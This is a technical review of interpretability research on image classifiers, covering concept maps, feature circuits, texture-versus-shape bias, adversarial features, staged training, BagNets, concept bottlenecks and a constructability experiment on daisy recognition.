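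To connect two concepts, the method applies the TCAV test between layers. It nudges the earlier layer's activations towards one concept and checks whether the later layer's activations move closer to the other. The strength of the connection is the share of image regions for which this happens, so 30 of 40 regions gives a strength of 0.75. This measures how consistently one concept supports the other, but not how much.

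In VGG16, the map for "tow truck" has colours and oriented patterns in the early layers. In the middle of the network, concepts for wheels and asphalt combine into one for wheels on a road. The last layer has one concept for the trucks and one for their surroundings, and both strongly influence the answer. Similarly, in InceptionV1's map for "jay", concepts for bird parts and tree branches in mixed4c contribute to the bird concepts in mixed5b, which separate blue jays from other jays.

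In three quite different networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end. This broadly supports the view that simple patterns combine into parts and parts into objects. That view usually leaves out the background, but the network also uses it, for example by recognising a tow truck partly by the road.

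Kowal and colleagues found that suppressing their concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. They also found that concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to come from image regions that produced higher class scores. These tests show that the concepts matter, but not how much of the network's behaviour the whole map accounts for, because nobody ran the network with only the mapped concepts active.

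The maps can still suggest why a network made a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified one tricycle as a rickshaw. Its activations for the wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four mapped layers onwards, those for the background and the folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. Removing the hood from the photograph would be an easy check of this explanation.

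### A vision transformer described by its features

Kim and colleagues did run the isolation test. Their residual replacement model describes a vision transformer by the features that sparse autoencoders find in its residual stream. The method selects the last-layer features most important to the class score, then the features in the previous layer that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer. It averages each feature over all positions in the image, which keeps the circuits small and limits the computation to a few seconds per image.

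They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with three transformers: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels. The table gives faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Parts in the circuit | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons selected by the method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
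| Features selected by the method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

These scores are impressive, and the random circuits show that not just any circuit would reach them. Features did much better than neurons, but this comparison was made in the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition. It didn't cover the units inside the blocks, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's claim that neurons are already good units of explanation.

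The other measures give the circuits weaker support. Removing the selected features from the classifier eliminated 99.6% of the behaviour by Kim and colleagues' measure, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%, so this test hardly distinguishes a good circuit from a bad one. They also tested the connections by removing a circuit's features in one layer and measuring how much the activation of its features in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54%, compared with 31–36% for random circuits, so much of what activates the later features must come from elsewhere in the network.

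A small version of the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is easy to follow. Features for green dominate the first six layers. Features for round shapes appear next and become features for round fruit, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears shortly before the end. Another circuit builds a detector for the upper half of a curve from colour contrasts, lines and simpler curves, much as InceptionV1 does, although the two architectures have little in common.

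*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for abstract ideas. When CLIP or DINO processes an icon for "angry", colours and simple shapes come first, then objects such as fire or a face, then the idea of anger. The models process icons that contain written words by a different route.

The best evidence that Kim and colleagues' features have the meanings people give them comes from removing some of them. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues removed misleading features like this one for seven classes, choosing each from a single photograph. They then scored how well the network could tell images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading cue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score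 rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 points. A specialised method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917.

Some of the network remains unexplained. The autoencoders can't reproduce the activations exactly, so the model includes error terms for the difference, and one of these is an input to a feature for the left side of an object. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits leave out attention. The circuits can show that green and round lead to Granny Smith, but not how the network combines evidence from different parts of the image.

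### Circuits more accurate than the network

Automatic methods often find a different circuit when researchers change a few of the example images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeating the search 1,000 times. Each run starts with 50 photographs of a class, deletes each one with a probability of 60%, and finds a circuit from the rest. A channel stays in the final circuit only if it is selected in more than 95% of runs.

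This comes with a guarantee. With at least 99.9% confidence, the decisions about which channels to keep would be the same after any r changes to the set of photographs, where

```
r  =  log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.6)  =  1.17, rounded down to 1
```

The default guarantee for images therefore covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. With 1,000 photographs per class, the method can delete many more in each run and still find good circuits, so the guarantee extends to 59 such changes.

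Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, keeping the selected channels at four points in the network and setting the others to zero.

| Test photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

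On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels, while the ordinary circuits used 70%. In a vision transformer, certification raised the best accuracy by at most two points.

The circuits probably do so much better than the whole network because each one is tested only on photographs of its own class. Removing channels that support other classes makes the network more likely to answer "crocodile", and a network that always gave that answer would score 100% on a test containing only crocodiles. Testing the circuits on photographs of other classes would show how often they wrongly identify an image as their own class. The ImageNet circuits were also tested on the same photographs used to find them.

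More importantly, an explanation should be judged by how well it matches the network's behaviour, not by its accuracy. The whole network recognises 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a faithful account of it should fail on most of the rest. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept channels for dials and watch faces and dropped others that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as removing misleading cues. Removing them could produce a better watch detector, but if the original network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of it has to include them. The guarantee is useful, but it covers only the circuit's stability and doesn't show that the circuit is faithful to the network.

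### Finding the connections that matter

Knowing which channels matter doesn't show how information travels between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) therefore look for connections among a vision transformer's attention heads and feedforward blocks, which are larger components than channels.

The Vi-CD method uses pairs of images, such as a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph with the zebra painted out. It goes through the network's connections one at a time and replaces what each carries with what it would carry for the painted-out version. If the zebra score hardly changes, it keeps the replacement. The remaining connections form the circuit.

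In an ordinary vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the network's connections classified photographs of their class almost perfectly. The best competing method, which estimates importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Circuits for similar classes also overlapped more. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers.

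These tests again use only photographs of the target class, and Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it is not much less accurate than the network, so a circuit that is far more accurate also qualifies. They partly make up for this by merging the circuits of two classes and showing that the merged circuit can tell those classes apart. The two images in each pair they use have the same background, so a connection that carries only background information appears to have no effect. The method is therefore suited to finding how a network recognises the truck itself, but would miss the contribution of the road that Kowal and colleagues found.

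Repeating the search with different photographs of the same class gave circuits with an intersection over union of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 100 connections share 75. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. But the overlap increased steadily with the number of photographs, so part of the variation comes from using too few.

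Interventions on CLIP provide better evidence that the circuits matter. CLIP sometimes classifies an object by a word written on the image, as with the labelled apple. The researchers found circuits for 13 words that often caused this error, then suppressed the text-related activity along the circuits' connections. For large text, the share of images misclassified as the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on images without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing text around the border reduced accuracy more, by about seven points. Suppressing random connections was much less effective.

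This result shows that the selected connections carry much of the text's influence. It doesn't show what a particular attention head detects, since the method doesn't label the components. Kim and colleagues' circuits have labels but leave out the attention heads.

### Texture or shape

Circuit scores measure how well an explanation reproduces a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs. Unusual images are a harder test, and several experiments with them challenge the idea that networks detect edges, then parts, then objects.

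In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues created 1,280 images, covering 16 kinds of object, in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

If the network combined edges into parts and parts into whole objects, a cat's outline should affect the classification more than it does. The deep layers may mostly collect textures, and a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads may respond largely to fur. But the network could still have shape detectors and give them little weight when a strong texture points to another class.

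The result also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81% of the time. The architecture hadn't changed, so the data largely determined which cue the network preferred, which supports training-level explanation. Kowal and colleagues found that networks trained on such images also had fewer low-level concepts.

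Tom Burgert and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. Testing a network on images with conflicting cues shows which cue it follows, but not how much it depends on either. Suppose a classifier loses 10 points of accuracy without texture and 40 without shape. It depends more on shape, yet it could still label an image "elephant" if the image combined vivid elephant skin with a distorted outline of a cat. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy remained.

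By this measure, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on *local* shape, meaning outlines within small regions of the image, rather than on texture. Modern training methods and newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, reduce this dependence considerably. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite images relied more on texture.

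Suppression seems the better way to measure what a network relies on, although it is hard to remove one cue without affecting others: smoothing away texture can also blur fine outlines. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a network that depends on small pieces of outline could easily be insensitive to the overall shape of a cat. Reliance on local shape fits well with the idea that networks build parts from edges. It remains doubtful that older convolutional networks, at least, then assemble those parts into a properly arranged object. BagNets, which process an image only in small patches, classify reasonably well without doing so.

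### How many parts a network needs

Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2024), divide an image into a coarse grid, typically 7×7, and search for the smallest sets of patches that keep the network's confidence at 90% or more of its full-image level when the rest of the image is hidden. They then remove patches from these sets one at a time and measure how quickly the confidence falls.

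Older convolutional networks tend to need only a few patches, and any of several different sets will do. For a photograph of a harvester, some small sets even produced more confidence than the whole image. Transformers and ConvNeXt take more patches into account, and losing one usually lowers their confidence only a little. In simplified form, the two kinds of network compute something like

```
older convolutional network     (wheel AND cab)  OR  (blades AND crop)  OR ...
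transformer or ConvNeXt         wheel + cab + blades + crop + ...
```

Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's activations, mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many images, made networks behave more like the first line, while layer or group normalisation made them behave more like the second. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network also came to behave more like the first.

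If this is right, "parts, then objects" describes at least two different computations. This is also a problem for circuits found from many photographs of one class. In a network of the first kind, such a circuit may combine several alternative routes, though the network needs only one of them for any given photograph. Ablating a single route would do little damage, even if the network used it for that photograph.

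### Patterns people can't see

All these experiments concern cues that people can recognise, such as fur, outlines and wheels. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can also learn from patterns people don't notice. They started from adversarial examples, which are images with pixel changes that people hardly see but that make a network give the wrong answer. They suggested that these changes alter features that help to predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded the mistakes as a kind of malfunction.

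They call a feature f useful if it tends to agree with the label y (+1 or −1 in the simplest case), meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive after someone slightly changes each image in the most harmful way. Suppose a feature is 0.2·y for 90% of images and −0.2·y for the rest. It is useful, because its average agreement is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. But if an invisible change to the pixels can move the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.34. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such a feature.

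To test whether networks learn from features like this, they altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as trucks. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, grouped into a few broad classes |
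|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. When every dog is labeled as the next class on the list, the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer, so a network that learned only from them would score below chance (10% on CIFAR-10) on ordinary photographs. Gabriel Goh, a co-author of *Curve Circuits*, later found that some robust features had leaked into the version with random labels, but they explained little of the accuracy in the last row. The networks must have learned mostly from patterns in the slight pixel changes, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs.

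The experiment limits what people can conclude from describing a network in terms of edges, parts and objects. A unit labelled "snout" might respond to snouts and also to a faint pattern that usually occurs with them, and neither the photographs that activate it most nor a hand-written label would reveal that pattern. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on invisible patterns when it can also use visible ones. It also doesn't directly contradict the circuit work, since a network can have clear curve detectors and still use invisible patterns.

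A circuit with a faithfulness score of 94% could still have misleading labels. The score measures whether the circuit's activations produce the right output, and an activation contributes equally whether it comes from a visible snout or from a pattern nobody can see. Adversarial examples would be a good way to test the labels. If a slight change to the pixels makes the network classify a husky as a teapot, a person couldn't predict that error from labels that mention only fur, ears and snouts.

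## Do models trained or organised in stages keep their accuracy and their meaning?

Researchers attach labels such as "snout" after training, so the labels can be wrong. Staged models are meant to avoid this by giving each part a role before training. This works only if the network still classifies well when each stage has its own target, and if each stage keeps the meaning its designers intended. A network can meet one of these conditions and fail the other, though people often treat them as a single requirement.

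### Training one layer at a time

In greedy layer-wise training, engineers attach a small auxiliary classifier to the first layer and train the two together to predict the image's label. They then freeze the layer, remove the auxiliary classifier, put a second layer on top and repeat the process. No layer receives any signal from the layers after it. (The extra classifiers in InceptionV1 only supplemented the error from the output, whereas these replace it.)

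Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) showed in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* that adding a layer needn't increase the training error. The new layer could copy its input, since a second ReLU doesn't change numbers that are already zero or positive, and the previous auxiliary classifier would then do as well as before. In practice, top-5 accuracy in an eight-layer network with linear auxiliary classifiers rose from about 23% after the first layer to almost 80% after the last. The network's top-1 accuracy was 58.1%, slightly above AlexNet's 56.5%.

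Top-1 accuracy was higher when the auxiliary classifiers had hidden layers, at 65.7% with one and 69.7% with two. Belilovsky and colleagues also trained VGG-11, a standard network, using auxiliary classifiers with two hidden layers. It reached 67.6%, compared with 67.9% for end-to-end training.

The hidden layers probably help because they make the training less short-sighted. A layer trained for a linear classifier keeps whatever is useful to that classifier right away, and may discard information that only later layers could use. Suppose a layer can pass on just two of three numbers. The first, a, agrees with the correct answer 80% of the time. The other two, b and c, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when they are equal:

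```
passed on      linear classifier now      with one more layer
a and b                80%                        80%
b and c                75%                       100%
```

A layer trained greedily with a linear classifier keeps a and b, and no later layer can recover c. With an auxiliary classifier that has a hidden layer, it would keep b and c.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, found evidence that early blocks lose useful information when each block is trained separately. They trained every block of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with its own linear classifier, and accuracy stopped improving after the early blocks. They then retrained all the later blocks end to end. This should have helped a lot if the early blocks had kept the useful information, but accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.8%, compared with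 94.8% for a network trained end to end from the start.

In the example, a layer with room for all three numbers would lose nothing. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, tested whether width helps real networks. They trained four-layer networks on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, then classified new images by their nearest neighbours. Making every layer 32 times as wide raised accuracy by 14.8 points for greedy training and 8.0 for end-to-end training, which put greedy training ahead. Part of the lead came from the end-to-end networks getting worse late in training. In one run, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.4% and ended at 75.4%, while greedy accuracy reached 78.3% and stayed near there. Because the networks are small and their accuracy is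 modest, the result is stronger evidence for the explanation than for choosing greedy training.

### Other local targets

Engineers can also choose a target that rewards a layer for keeping information. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) proposed Greedy InfoMax, which needs no labels. It cuts each image into overlapping patches. Using its representation of one patch, a module must distinguish the representation of a patch lower in the same image from 16 others drawn at random. To do this well, it has to keep properties that neighbouring patches share, such as the object they belong to.

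A ResNet-50 was split into three modules and trained on STL-10, which has few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones. A linear classifier on the last module was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the same method trained end to end. The end-to-end result varied by about three points between runs, so the two are better described as tied. When each module was trained to predict the labels instead, accuracy was only 65.2%.

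Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, from 2022, changes the target in another way. Each layer sees an image together with a label and has to detect whether they belong together. It does so through its "goodness", the sum of its squared activations, which should be above a threshold for correct pairs and below it for incorrect ones. With a threshold of 5, this layer would succeed:

```
husky photo, label "husky"      (3, 1, 0)      9 + 1 + 0  =  10
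husky photo, label "teapot"     (1, 1, 1)      1 + 1 + 1  =   3
```

The layer then rescales its activations to length 1 before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could get the answer from their length alone. The original version has to try every possible label to classify a new photograph, which would take 1,000 passes for ImageNet. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) avoids these repeated passes by giving each layer a few learned directions per class and comparing the activations with all of them at once. The method's accuracy was close to that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (83.1% against 84.4%) but much lower on ImageNet (25.7% against 71.6%).

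In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how much of Forward-Forward's weakness comes from isolating the layers. They divided a 12-layer network into blocks, kept the Forward-Forward target, and let the training signal travel within each block but not between blocks.

| Layers in each block | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% |
| 2 | 58.1% |
| 3 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 72.2% |
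| 6 | 76.2% |
| 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary end-to-end training | 85.7% |

Letting the layers cooperate removes 26 of the 33 points between the first row and the last. The remaining seven come from the target itself and other differences in training. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why isolated layers do worse. All the layers train at the same time, so each one learns from inputs that keep changing. The representations of all images also tend to become more alike in deeper layers, which leaves those layers little to learn from, although the proof of this assumes independent random weights.

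The most accurate recent methods let some information flow backwards. In *MAN++* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each block's auxiliary network partly copies a moving average of the next block's weights, so the block trains against layers similar to those that will use its output. In *LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026), each block first learns without labels to predict hidden parts of the image, then learns to classify. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

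| Network | Separate stages | Trained in stages | End to end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 78.7% | 78.4% | Su and colleagues |
| VGG-13 | 10 | 69.1% | 71.6% | Su and colleagues |
| VGG-11 | nearly every layer | 67.6% | 67.9% | Belilovsky and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 55.8% | 76.1% | Grigore and colleagues |

So a network can be trained in stages with little or no loss of accuracy, but mostly when the stages are few and deep or the auxiliary networks are substantial. A quarter of ResNet-152 has about 38 layers, and training assigns no meaning to any layer inside it. Grigore and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a vision transformer with 12 blocks. On CIFAR-10, training one block at a time gave 76.7% accuracy, training four together gave 86.2%, and training all 12 gave 87.3%. They also ran several older methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where Greedy InfoMax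 reached only 3.1% despite its success on STL-10.

Most of these researchers want to save memory or imitate the brain, and few promise readable layers. The four-stage ResNet-152 needed 14 gigabytes of memory per processor instead of 26.

### What a local target leaves open

Most of these methods train every stage on the same target. A layer trained to predict the label "husky" as accurately as possible need not detect fur, ears or anything else with a name. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* presents each layer's class prediction as an aid to interpretation. These predictions show where in the network the answer becomes clear, but not why a layer predicts "husky".

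The local training target also doesn't determine what individual units do. If a layer's output is rotated, its linear auxiliary classifier can compensate, so the local loss stays the same. The later layers could compensate in the same way in Bau and colleagues' test. The ReLU may favour some axes, but this applies to end-to-end training too.

Giving every layer the same target may even make their roles less distinct. Sakamoto and Sato measured how strongly each layer's activations depended on the image and on the label during training. With end-to-end training, the middle layers of deeper networks discarded information about the image while the last layer kept a strong dependence on it, a pattern they call layer-role differentiation. With layer-wise training, all the layers changed in much the same way. The difference suggests that layers develop different roles through cooperation, which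 staged training removes.

Locally trained layers can still be readable. Löwe and colleagues displayed image patches that excite single units in Greedy InfoMax, and units in later modules seemed to respond to more meaningful things. But they had to look for those meanings after training, as one would with InceptionV1. *Smooth InfoMax* (Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas, 2024) adds a constraint to make the modules more readable. It pushes each module's outputs towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that small changes to the outputs have gradual effects and researchers can analyse them more easily. The paper tests this method on speech, and researchers still have to interpret the outputs after training.

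A stage has a meaning from the start only if it is trained to predict something that has a name. *Interpreting Hierarchichal Data Features* (Figueiredo, 2018) trains a middle layer to predict broad classes and feeds its predictions into the layer that predicts specific ones. This is a small step, and other designs go much further.

### BagNets

In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, whose last step people can follow exactly. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that never sees more than a small patch of the image at a time. It gives every patch a score for each class, and the average over all the patches is the score for the image. With three patches and two classes, the calculation might be

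```
patch            husky     timber wolf     difference
muzzle             5            4              +1
blue eye           7            1              +6
snow               3            4              −1

average            5            3              +2
```

The table shows why the network answers "husky". The snow slightly favours the wolf, and without the eye the two classes would tie at 4. The network calculates its answer directly from these contributions, so no second model has to estimate them. Shuffling the patches would leave the answer unchanged, so the network can't be using their arrangement.

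| Patch width | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 87.6% |

BagNets need patches of only 17 by 17 pixels to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, although ordinary ResNets exceed 92%. The patch scores also show that BagNets sometimes rely on features that aren't part of the object. They recognise a tench, a kind of fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because many of the training photographs show anglers holding up their catch.

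Brendel and Bethge argue that older networks work much like BagNets. When they scrambled photographs into textures that kept local patterns but destroyed their overall arrangement, the top-5 accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This makes BagNets a useful rough model of such networks, though two networks can agree on many images for different reasons.

A BagNet can be interpreted only from the patch scores onwards. Dozens of ordinary learned layers turn the patch showing the blue eye into a score of 7, and nobody knows how. But the design guarantees that a patch's score depends only on what is inside that patch, which greatly narrows the search for an explanation.

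### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", and a second part predicts the class from those concepts alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts.

| Training | Species accuracy |
|---|---|
| No concepts, end to end | 82.5% |
| Both parts together | 80.1% |
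| Concepts first, then species from predicted concepts | 75.7% |
| Each part separately, species from true concepts | 76.0% |

All three concept models predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly. Users can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes, which they can't do with an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis, correcting just a couple of them made the predicted severity noticeably more accurate.

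However, the number in the "red wing" unit may also carry information unrelated to whether the wing is red, which the second part of the model can then use. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the unit gives 0.62 for one species and 0.71 for another, and both have red wings. Both numbers round to "yes", but if the second part receives them unrounded, it can separate the species with a threshold of 0.66.

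Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for images without 4s or 5s, so the model should have had to guess, but it was right about 69% of the time. The concept scores must have carried information about the other digits.

The bird data has another weakness. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, to smooth out labelling mistakes. A network can therefore predict "red wing" correctly for a bird whose wing is hidden, by recognising the species from its head and inferring the wing colour. High concept accuracy doesn't show whether the network is inferring concepts from the species in this way. In 2021 Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to check which regions of the image concept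 predictions came from, and found that these often didn't match the relevant part of the bird. Saliency maps are unreliable, so covering the wing and measuring the concept prediction again would be a more convincing check.

The simplest fix for leakage is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. Training the second part on the true concepts also helps, because it then can't learn from the hidden signals. Both tend to reduce accuracy when the named concepts aren't enough to identify the class. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed adding a side channel, a few extra unnamed units that can carry the missing information, so that the model is less likely to encode it in "red wing". They also predicted the concepts one after another, since a bird with one red patch is more likely to have a second. The side channel makes it explicit that the named concepts are incomplete, but the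 more information it carries, the less they explain.

Labelling concepts by hand for all of ImageNet would be very expensive, so in 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues had a language model propose concepts and used CLIP to detect them. Their model, which has thousands of named units, reached about 72% top-1 accuracy, slightly below the 76% of the ResNet-50 it was built from. But high accuracy doesn't show that the names matter. Divyansh Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 that even randomly chosen concepts can give high accuracy if the last layer can combine enough of them, since a large set of arbitrary directions preserves most of the information in a layer. They therefore recommend comparing models that use only a few concepts per answer. This seems right, and it also keeps the explanations short enough for people to read.

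### Prototypes tested on people

The prototype networks that Rudin favours, which compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, don't need named concepts. Their explanation is the model's own calculation, as in a BagNet, but it makes sense to a person only if the parts and examples that the network scores as similar also look similar to them.

Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network's similarity scores can differ from what people see as similar. By changing pixels too slightly for people to notice, they made a prototype match a quite different part of the image. Ordinary image compression, which leaves marks few people see, also affected the scores. "This looks like that" may be true of the network's activations even when the two patches look nothing alike to a person, or look alike for reasons that don't affect the activations.

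The highlighted patch may not be the cause of the match. In most prototype networks, the underlying layers have receptive fields that cover much or all of the photograph, so a similarity score at a bird's head can depend on the branch the bird is sitting on. A BagNet prevents this by limiting each feature's receptive field to a small patch of the image.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on people in 2022, including prototype networks and the patch scores of BagNets. Participants often rated the similarity of two patches differently from the network. They also tended to trust a prediction that came with an explanation even when it was wrong, and had difficulty using the explanations to pick out the correct answer. These findings are a serious problem for a method whose main claimed advantage is that users can check it. However, the study tested particular displays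 on people with little training, and bird experts might do better.

### Rebuilding a network piece by piece

A more ambitious idea is to give every part of the network a readable function, starting from what an ordinary network has learned. Researchers would work out what each part does, describe it plainly, correct anything they don't like, and train a small new model to imitate a person following that description. One of these models might take the positions of windows, wheels and a car body and output the position of a car. If the researchers had misread the original network, the network built from these models should classify less accurately, which would reveal the mistake.

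The difficulty is choosing the size of the parts. A part that only checks whether two inputs are both active is easy to copy exactly, but a list of ten thousand such parts doesn't explain the network. Larger parts, such as "recognise a dog", can be described easily, though the description leaves out most of what the network has learned about dogs. The small models could also learn their own shortcuts, as concept bottlenecks do. A small first test would be to replace the output of one InceptionV1 curve detector with numbers that people assign by looking at the image, and measure how much accuracy falls.

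In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon proposed skipping the original network and having language models write an AI system in ordinary code, a plan they call constructability. The language models would improve the system through pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before accepting. Where plain code is too hard to write, the plan would allow very small networks with narrow tasks. Segerie and Gédéon are mainly uncertain whether such a system can ever match a large trained network.

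Their most interesting evidence that it might is the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points over ten major versions while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. But chess has exact rules, and fast search helps a program play it well, whereas nobody knows a comparable procedure for recognising a husky. In 2020, after the ten versions they counted, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

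The project's code page, *Alexplainable* by joy-void-joy, describes a test of the idea on ImageNet. The language model Claude described photographs one at a time and merged its descriptions into a graph of features. After ten images, the graph had some sensible branches, such as safety warnings on the signs of a temporary fence, but also useless entries like "timestamp", and it was growing in proportion to the number of images. Other software cut the photographs into segments. Language models sorted these too unreliably, so the researchers sorted them by hand.

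They then built a recogniser for a single class, the daisy, from a much simpler graph they had written themselves:

```
daisy
   flower head     from the petal and disk networks
   leaf
   stem
```

Each part was a network with at most three convolutional layers and fewer than 1,000 weights. The flower-head network took only the outputs of the petal and disk networks as input (the disk is the yellow centre). It reached 85% accuracy, and the leaf and stem networks reached about 90%. The complete recogniser was right 76% of the time on a test where half the photographs showed daisies, so guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network of similar size, not organised into readable parts, scored 92%, with a third as many errors.

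The parts didn't all keep their meaning either. On a whole photograph, the petal network responded to petals, but the disk network responded to the wrong things. One likely reason is that the networks had trained only on segments cut out against a black background, so the disk network had never had to ignore grass or sky. When the researchers synthesised images to excite the petal, leaf and disk networks, joy-void-joy judged the results "not interpretable", although the disk network's image came close, showing something like yellow disks. Such images are weak evidence about a unit. The mistake on the whole photograph is more worrying, because the disk network was named for disks, trained to detect them and given good training data for that task, but still responded to other things.

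A more encouraging result is that accuracy didn't noticeably fall when Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal network with another, trained from different random weights on slightly different data. If parts are interchangeable like this, people can repair one without retraining the rest. But the test needs a control, because if the flower-head network relied mostly on the disk, even a useless petal network would have made little difference to accuracy.

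The language models of 2024 did the sorting and tidying badly. Because the coding agents of 2026 are far more capable, repeating the daisy trial would now be cheap and would test the idea much more fairly. Agents could also run the checks that the original trial lacked, such as testing the disk network on whole photographs of fried eggs and yellow buttons before accepting it.
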